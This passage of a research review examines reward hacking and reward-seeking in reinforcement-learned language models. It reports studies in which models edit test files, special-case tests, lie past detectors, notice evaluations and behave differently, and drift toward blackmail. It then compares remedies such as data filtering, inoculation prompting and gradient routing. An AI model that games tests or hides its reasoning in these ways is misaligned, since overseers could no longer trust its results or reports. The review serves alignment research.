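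Metagaming became more common during the run, on tests of both capabilities and alignment. For example, on alignment evaluations, the share of responses in which the model remarked that the scenario looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in the scenario about falsified reports, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for a grader in its environment.

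Metagaming is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the contrastive gap, because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it, or follow a grader without mentioning it. In a scenario where the model reported its own answers to a safety board, its reasoning about oversight increased, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that the successful reward hacking they observed stayed "very low" across the run's training environments. This is the best evidence in these studies that mostly accurate rewards can increase reasoning about graders. If the model rarely gained by cheating, thinking about the grader was probably useful for some other reason, such as helping it interpret unclear instructions.

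But even a few successful cheats on hard problems could have a disproportionate effect on training. Suppose a model fails 15 of 16 attempts at a hard problem and cheats successfully on the other. If OpenAI had used GRPO, the cheat's advantage would be about 3.9, compared with 1 for a correct answer in a group where half the answers are correct. The low hacking rate also leaves out cheats nobody noticed, and wrong answers that passed weak tests without any attempt to cheat.

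Later safety training reduced metagaming unevenly. Between the end of the capability run and deployment, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the scenario about falsified reports, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers don't yet know whether the large drop in metagaming means that the model's reasons changed or that it stopped writing them down.

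### Do models trained this way exploit weak graders?

If reinforcement learning makes models seek reward, it should make them exploit flawed measures more often. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested this in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer service agent was supposed to give every customer a link to rate its performance, and the researchers measured whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers. In another, an agent had to summarise an article, but the task file was empty. The agent could pass a loose automatic check by inventing a summary.

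The two multiple-choice settings come closest to measuring reward-seeking. In one, the model was told in the prompt that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. In the other, the model chose between a misaligned action with a high reward and an aligned action without one.

The researchers compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploitation increased in all four, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a 170% increase would raise an exploitation rate of 10% to 27%. The smallest increase was in a model that had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other models before the reinforcement learning. On average, exploitation rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones.

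Some of this increase may be due to the later models being more able to cheat, not more motivated to, since the earlier models sometimes struggled to get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat at all. Reasoning itself might also explain some of it. When the researchers gave six frontier models more room to reason, without further training, all six exploited flaws more often, although the difference was within the margin of error for three.

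The concentration in coding fits two explanations. The models may have cheated on coding problems during training and been rewarded for it, or they may have learned to reason more thoroughly about coding by solving problems honestly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations because they had no access to the training data.

A controlled experiment on logic puzzles supports the view that flawed rewards cause reward hacking. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to infer a general rule from examples. When the training reward checked only whether the output gave the right answers for the given cases, the models learned shortcuts that passed without finding the rule. Training with a stricter check, which also required the output to work on logically equivalent versions of the puzzle, eliminated the shortcuts. This is good evidence that more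 accurate rewards prevent this particular hack. The experiment doesn't show what the strictly trained models would do if they later recognised that a grader was weak.

A model might also seek reward only where it expects a grader. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a second-hand source, Anthropic's Qi and colleagues reported in August 2026 that a Claude model they had deliberately trained on the worst environments they could find largely confined its misconduct to tasks that looked graded. The same post describes a similar theory from the writer Nostalgebraist, who thinks that quick habits, such as an annoying writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, but planned cheating mostly doesn't. That theory is based on everyday experience with two models rather than on an experiment.

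If the theory is right, reward-seeking would do less harm in ordinary conversations than one would expect from cheating rates on benchmarks. It would still matter wherever deployed agents work with visible tests. It would also make good behaviour in a safety evaluation harder to interpret, because a reward-seeker would behave well if it expected the grader to reward that.

### None of these studies isolates accurate rewards

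The main weakness in the case against accurate rewards is that every production model in these studies probably received some inaccurate ones. Zhang cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. This shows how hard it is to make rewards accurate, though such tasks don't necessarily reward dishonesty, since they accept correct solutions too. In its assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

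Højmark and colleagues also have direct evidence that flawed rewards increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

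The result shows that flawed rewards can increase reward-seeking, but no comparison model was trained on the same tasks with accurate rewards, so some of the increase might have happened with accurate rewards too. The original gpt-oss-120b's 33-point gap can't be attributed to either kind of reward, because it reflects earlier training whose rewards outsiders can't check.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that reward-seeking would be a problem even with a perfect grader, because the model could misbehave where nobody grades it. This is a good reason to worry about an existing reward-seeker, but it isn't evidence that training with a perfect grader would produce one. In the controls that Wong and colleagues ran without loopholes, the model hardly ever cheated when it later had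 the chance, which suggests the opposite, though the model was small and had its reasoning mode switched off.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most direct experiment would repeat Redwood's training with one change. Researchers would train several copies of one model on coding tasks whose test files the model can edit. They would train the same number of copies on the same tasks with protected tests, checked thoroughly enough that wrong solutions almost never pass. Then they would measure the contrastive gap in every copy and the original model, and how often each one cheats when the grader is weak.

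If the gap grew only with editable tests, flawed rewards would be the likely cause. If it also grew with protected tests, accurate rewards would be enough to increase reward-seeking, so better labels could not fully prevent it. If the gap grew with protected tests but cheating stayed rare, that would suggest that models follow a grader's harmless style preferences but do not cheat to satisfy it, which would undermine the third premise.

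These measurements would require fewer fine-tuned models than those on o3. The 11 models to test would be the original and five copies in each of the two groups. With one coding-style choice, three rivals to the grader and two directions of belief, each model would need six fine-tuned versions, or 66 in total. The o3 study used 144 for its coding-style measurements alone.

Zhang has already used parts of this design, training small models on the same tasks, seeds and amount of computation and changing only whether the rewards came from a benchmark's original tests or from a much larger set. After 400 steps, the models trained on the larger set solved only 0.2 percentage points more of the held-out problems, and the share of rewards that went to wrong programs didn't grow during training. Zhang measured whether the code was correct, not why the models wrote it. But the result suggests that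 models don't always learn to exploit weak tests, so a comparison also needs tests weak enough to produce some reward hacking.

Accurate rewards may be easier to guarantee outside ordinary programming. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used formal policies, including published access-control rules, for which a program can calculate exact rewards for both the answer and the steps towards it. In every replication run, models trained with a flawed verifier got less true reward than models trained on exact rewards. However, the tasks based on the published policies were so easy that the models had little left to learn. Researchers would need problems that are hard for the model but still possible to grade exactly, such as proofs that a computer can check.

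The model would also have to be capable enough to reason about graders, so even if a small model trained on accurate rewards did not seek reward, a larger one might still learn to. Testing several checkpoints and model sizes would show whether the gap starts to grow once models begin to mention graders in their reasoning.

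## What do better labels fix, and what has to be fixed another way?

Better labels prevent cheating that a model would otherwise learn from wrong scores or from examples of cheating. They help much less with causes of cheating that remain even when every label is right. Labels are still well worth improving, because a few bad training examples can do a lot of damage.

### Removing about 187 cheats

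*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding task with a true reward that a program can check exactly. The model must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives a solution file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, so the model can earn it by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem.

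The researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write about 16,000 solutions as training data for smaller models. Nobody told it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every solution that earned the proxy reward, as developers commonly do. That left 15,599 examples, of which roughly 187 (about 1.2%) were cheats.

These examples had little effect until the smaller models were trained by reinforcement learning with the proxy reward. Only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat without it, cheated in 80–90% of responses at their peak in training and in over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the fine-tuning, so models differ in how easily they learn to cheat.

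The researchers then removed every cheat from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Cheating would still have been rewarded, but the model rarely tried it, so training rarely reinforced it. Azarbal and colleagues also removed the cheats but saw cheating rise. The prompt probably explains the difference. In the Qwen experiment, o4-mini wrote its solutions under the same prompt that the smaller models trained on, and that prompt did not recommend cheating.

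Removing only some of the cheats from the fine-tuning examples may not be enough. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheats. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at roughly 45–52% when 10% or 20% were. But Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in all three cases, and a lower share of cheats only delayed this. Clean examples would not have been enough for the two models that learned to cheat without any fine-tuning, because they could learn to do so from the flawed reward alone.

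### Penalties that still leave a profit

Khalifa and colleagues also tried leaving the cheats in the fine-tuning data and penalising cheating during reinforcement learning. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0 and a cheat earned 1 − *p*, with *p* set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Every penalty brought cheating below 20% while the true reward kept improving, and larger penalties worked better. Cheating also fell on other coding problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

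Even with the largest of these penalties, a cheat still earns more reward than an honest failure, which may be why some cheating remained. Suppose six of eight attempts solve a problem honestly, one cheats and earns 0.25, and one fails. The average reward is about 0.78, so training discourages the cheat. If the other seven attempts all fail, the cheat has the highest reward in the group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the cheat's advantage is about 2.6 whether it earns 0.25 or 1. Ignoring the small formatting reward, the penalty makes no difference on problems the model can't solve unless it removes the whole gain from cheating.

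In Countdown-Code, filtering the data worked better than penalties, whereas Wong and colleagues found that penalties worked slightly better than dropping cheating solutions during reinforcement learning. The Countdown-Code filter acted earlier, before the model had learned to cheat, and had to check each solution only once. That check is easy for arithmetic, but few tasks have a true reward that a program can calculate exactly.

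### A more accurate lie detector

Another test of better labels comes from Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write emails as an assistant, using a reward model trained on the verdicts of a lie detector, a probe that read a model's activations. The labels ranked truthful emails above lies the detector caught, but ranked lies it missed above truthful emails.

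With a detector that catches 70% of lies, a lie beats a truthful email in 30% of comparisons, so honesty is still the better strategy on average. But the missed lies may share a pattern, and a model that learns it can lie and score higher than an honest model. With a detector that catches 95% of lies, only 5% of comparisons reward lying, so the model has fewer examples from which to learn the pattern.

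With the 95% detector, ordinary reinforcement learning cut deception from 11.2% of responses to 4.4%, so more accurate labels were enough for training to reduce lying. The remaining 4.4% doesn't show what perfect labels would achieve, because the labels still favoured the lies the detector missed.

### Reversing the change of prompt

Recontextualised training made cheating worse in the original experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, but it can also reduce cheating. The developer generates answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, scores them as usual, and trains the model on them under a more permissive prompt. For example, the model could write code after an instruction never to hard-code test cases, and then be trained on that code with the instruction removed.

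A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can work even when the reward is wrong. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its responses to a neutral prompt and 2% of its responses to one that discourages cheating. Suppose also that the flawed reward makes a cheating response twice as likely as an honest one to enter the training data.

| Prompt used to generate answers | Cheating before selection | Cheating in the training data |
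|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 9.5% |
| Discouraging, with a strong effect | 2% | 3.9% |
| Discouraging, with a weak effect | 4% | 7.7% |

If the model learns to answer the neutral prompt the way the training data does, ordinary training raises its cheating from 5% to 9.5%. Recontextualised training lowers it to 3.9% if the discouraging prompt has a strong effect, but raises it to 7.7% if the effect is weak. So the method needs the two prompts to produce very different rates of cheating. That difference might disappear over a long training run if the model started to answer both prompts alike. The researchers mention this risk but have not seen it happen.

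In one of their tests, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each task, and a judge picked the one that scored best on an easily gamed measure, such as the use of certain keywords. Fine-tuning on the winners made the model game such measures more. Recontextualised training on winners chosen in the same way made it game them less than it had before training. Using one prompt throughout increased gaming, even when that prompt discouraged it. An instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better as the training prompt than one naming the exact trick, which is useful because developers often can't predict which trick a model will find.

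The version of the paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports that the method prevented models from learning four kinds of misbehaviour: special-casing wrong tests, overwriting the functions that evaluate their code, being sycophantic, and overfitting evaluation criteria at the expense of answer quality.

The method has drawbacks when the labels are already good. With the 95% lie detector, recontextualised training reduced deception to 6.0%, compared with 4.4% for ordinary training. The standard errors are 0.8 and 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance, but recontextualised training also gave a lower true reward, 1.71 instead of 1.90. Recontextualised models also followed instructions somewhat less well in some tests, which makes sense because training repeatedly pairs a request to lie with an honest answer. It also became harder to get the models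 to misbehave on request, which is usually welcome but can hinder a developer who wants to find loopholes in a coding environment.

Recontextualised training is therefore best suited to cases where a developer has reason to distrust the labels. None of these tests used perfect labels, so they don't show that the method would reduce cheating that arises despite perfect labels. Keeping the original prompt during training is a simpler remedy for the rise in cheating that Azarbal and colleagues first found, and direct evidence supports it.

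### Asking for the cheat during training

Inoculation prompting also trains under a prompt that permits cheating, but it doesn't discourage cheating when the answers are written. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took fine-tuning data containing unwanted behaviour and changed the prompts to request it. For example, if the data contained code that worked only on the given tests, the new prompt asked for such code. In four settings, models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skills the data was supposed to teach.

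The likely reason is that the model already gives a cheat a fairly high probability when the prompt asks for one, so training has less to change, and what does change depends partly on the prompt. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts that elicit more of the behaviour before training protect better when used during training, which fits this explanation.

The behaviour may still appear when a user asks for it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned three open models on special-cased solutions to short coding problems, using a form of inoculation that mixes in honest examples. They also tried replacing the English request to cheat with a new token, a made-up word that the model learns beforehand and the developer deletes before release so that no user can type it. The table shows how often each model special-cased new problems. "Asked to cheat" means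 the prompt contained the English request from training or a close variant.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation, not asked to cheat | 96.3% | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| English inoculation, not asked to cheat | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Original model, asked to cheat | 31.5% | 96.9% | 40.1% |
| English inoculation, asked to cheat | 75.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Inoculation with a deleted token, asked to cheat | 29.7% | 73.7% | 10.4% |

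Inoculation was very effective when nobody asked for a cheat. When someone did, the English version left Qwen and OLMo about twice as likely to comply as before training. This may be acceptable for special-casing, since a user who asks for code that only passes the tests gets what they asked for. A more serious problem is that misbehaviour can return under prompts that don't request it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 models that had trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". In earlier work, this kind of training had reduced misalignment on standard tests, but the inoculated models misbehaved under various other system prompts, including a benign one.

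In reinforcement learning, inoculation has another drawback. The model writes its own answers under the prompt that asks for cheating, so it cheats more during training and gets less practice at the real task. In Countdown-Code, inoculated models cheated in nearly all of their training responses but almost never cheated after the instruction was removed. However, the true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Africa and Holmes also cite Wong and colleagues' finding that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

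Developers can also use inoculation to stop cheating from leading to broader misconduct. The training prompt describes cheating as acceptable, and no attempt is made to stop the cheating itself. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct learned to exploit coding tasks during reinforcement learning and became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in test scenarios. With inoculation, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Closing the loopholes also prevented the rise in misalignment, which further supports making rewards accurate. The paper mentions another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested, so the effect may not be reliable. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has still used the method in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup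 for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Confining the cheating to parts that can be deleted

Gradient routing uses a cheating detector to decide which parts of the network learn from a response. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of neurons to a model whose original weights stay fixed, one for behaviour they want to keep and one for behaviour they want to remove. Both sets are active while the model writes its responses. If the detector flags a response, only the removable set learns from it. Otherwise, both sets do. The researchers delete the removable set before releasing the model.

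Penalising detected cheats gives a model an incentive to find cheats that the detector misses. Gradient routing doesn't change the reward, so an undetected cheat earns no more than a detected one. Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, using a detector that recognised only one cheat, rewriting the tests to accept anything. With a penalty, the model stopped using that cheat but learned to delete the rule that each number must appear once, and it cheated this way, undetected, in about 26% of responses.

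With gradient routing, the model cheated in 1.6% of responses after the deletion, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, it solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems than it had before reinforcement learning. Deletion without routing also helped. The model cheated in most of its responses with no remedy, but in about 22% when the researchers let both sets of neurons learn from everything and then deleted one. It also solved about as many problems as it did with routing. Routing added the further drop in cheating from 22% to 1.6%. During training, the model used the obvious cheat so often that other kinds of cheating had little to add, and it never learned them.

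Ward and colleagues also compared gradient routing with filtering by perfect labels. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on long coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. One copy trained only on the honest half. Another trained with gradient routing, using labels on a fifth of the cheating sessions. Without encouragement to cheat, both copies cheated on fewer than about 5% of test tasks. When the prompt told them to subvert the task, the copy trained on filtered data cheated on roughly 30% of tasks, about the same as the model before fine-tuning, while the gradient-routed copy never cheated. The two copies solved about as many tasks honestly.

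Perfect filtering kept Qwen3-32B from learning to cheat more, but it didn't remove the model's existing willingness to cheat on request. It's debatable whether developers should want to remove that willingness, since the model trained with gradient routing was ignoring its instructions. The comparison used one training run per method and only 99 tasks.

Gradient routing can remove useful skills along with the cheating. Africa and Holmes tested it on their special-casing data, and it cut special-casing to between 2% and 5% for Gemma and OLMo. But Gemma then wrote correct code for only 32.3% of problems and OLMo for 49.9%, compared with 67.0% and 60.3% after English inoculation. Their Qwen runs broke down altogether. Ward and colleagues also point out that a model that cheats on every problem during training produces no honest work to learn from. They chose settings where penalties were known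 to fail, so their results don't show how often developers would need an alternative.

Developers could in principle also route honest answers whose reasoning contains a plan to cheat. The part of the network they keep would then learn only from the other answers. Ward and colleagues didn't test this.

### Labels on the reasoning

The most direct response to bad reasoning before a good answer is to label the reasoning too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts outcome rewards with process rewards, which add up a score for every step:

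R(process) = Σ *r*(step *t*, given the problem and the earlier steps), summed over all steps *t*

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024) is credited with showing that labels on each step can improve mathematical reasoning. These labels give more frequent feedback than outcome labels, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to game.

Correct outcome labels reward many bad steps. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each step judged in about 1,000 of a small Qwen model's solutions to maths problems. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% were right. An outcome reward would reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those right ones.

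Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that jump to the right answer without deriving it. They suspect the model often remembers the answer from earlier training. They trained a reward model to score each whole solution against a list of criteria for that problem, and used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. These jumps became 71% less common than when only the final answer was rewarded. On a set of competition problems, the share solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

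Scores for reasoning are also proxy rewards that models can game. Xie and colleagues found that when a single score covered the whole solution, the model learned to rewrite and recheck its work repeatedly, because the criteria rewarded visible effort. It did this in 48.1% of its attempts at one competition and often failed to finish. Their method scores each step separately and adds that score to the usual advantage for a correct answer. This reduced the looping to 26.5%, and the share of attempts with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The researchers say their design removes the incentive to loop, but the remaining looping suggests that some incentive, or at least the habit, persists.

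*LongTraceRL* (2026) limits the problem by rewarding reasoning only when the final answer is correct. A model then can't make up for a wrong answer with reasoning that looks good, but among correct answers the reward can still favour sound solutions over shortcuts. This design would suit the vowel task, where two responses can end in the same honest function after very different reasoning.

These experiments labelled whether reasoning was sound, not whether it included a plan to cheat, which is harder to define. A model should be able to write in its reasoning that a test is wrong, because it may need to tell the user. A sensible label would therefore penalise a plan to special-case the test but not the remark that the test is wrong. Training against suspicious reasoning also risks teaching a model to hide it.

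Such labels would need to be fairly accurate. In the earlier invented example, reasoning about how to pass the tests appeared in 43% of the honest answers written under the urging prompt, compared with 10% of responses to the neutral prompt. If a judge removed three-quarters of the honest answers with that reasoning, it would still appear in about 16% of the training data. The judge would have to remove about 85% of those answers to match the neutral prompt's 10%.

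### Matching the remedy to the cause

Making labels more accurate and making them cover more cases are different improvements. Correcting the score given to a cheating solution makes a label more accurate. Moving the coin in CoinRun extended the rewards to new situations, although the old rewards were all accurate. Adding more labels of the same kind may do neither, as when a developer collects thousands more correct answers from a teacher model that cheats.

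Many controlled experiments show that broader coverage helps with proxy features, at least when researchers know what to vary. No remedy for reward-seeking has clear support.

| Mechanism | Do more accurate labels help? | Does wider coverage help? | Other remedies with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed rewards or cheats in the training data | Yes, often greatly | Yes, if it exposes cheats that the checks missed | Recontextualised training in the protective direction; inoculation prompting; gradient routing |
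| Reinforced reasoning before honest answers | Not if they judge only the answer; labels on reasoning might | Untested | Training with the prompt that produced the answers |
| Selection effects when a detector screens out cheats | Labelling every replaced test might help | Yes, if the caught cheats get a low reward instead of no label | Penalties large enough to cancel the gain from cheating |
| Subliminal learning | Little, because a content filter can pass every example and the trait can still spread | No, if the extra data comes from the same teacher | A teacher with a different base model |
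| Proxy features that fit every label | No, if the labels are already correct | Yes, if it includes cases where the rules disagree | Choosing training environments where the model does much worse than it could |
| Optimisation against a learned reward | Yes, but correct labels are not enough | Yes, especially labels on the policy's newest responses | Limits on how far the policy moves; pessimistic reward models |
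| Reward-seeking | Probably, since flawed rewards can increase it | Unclear; it can't separate the two motives while every reward is accurate | None established |
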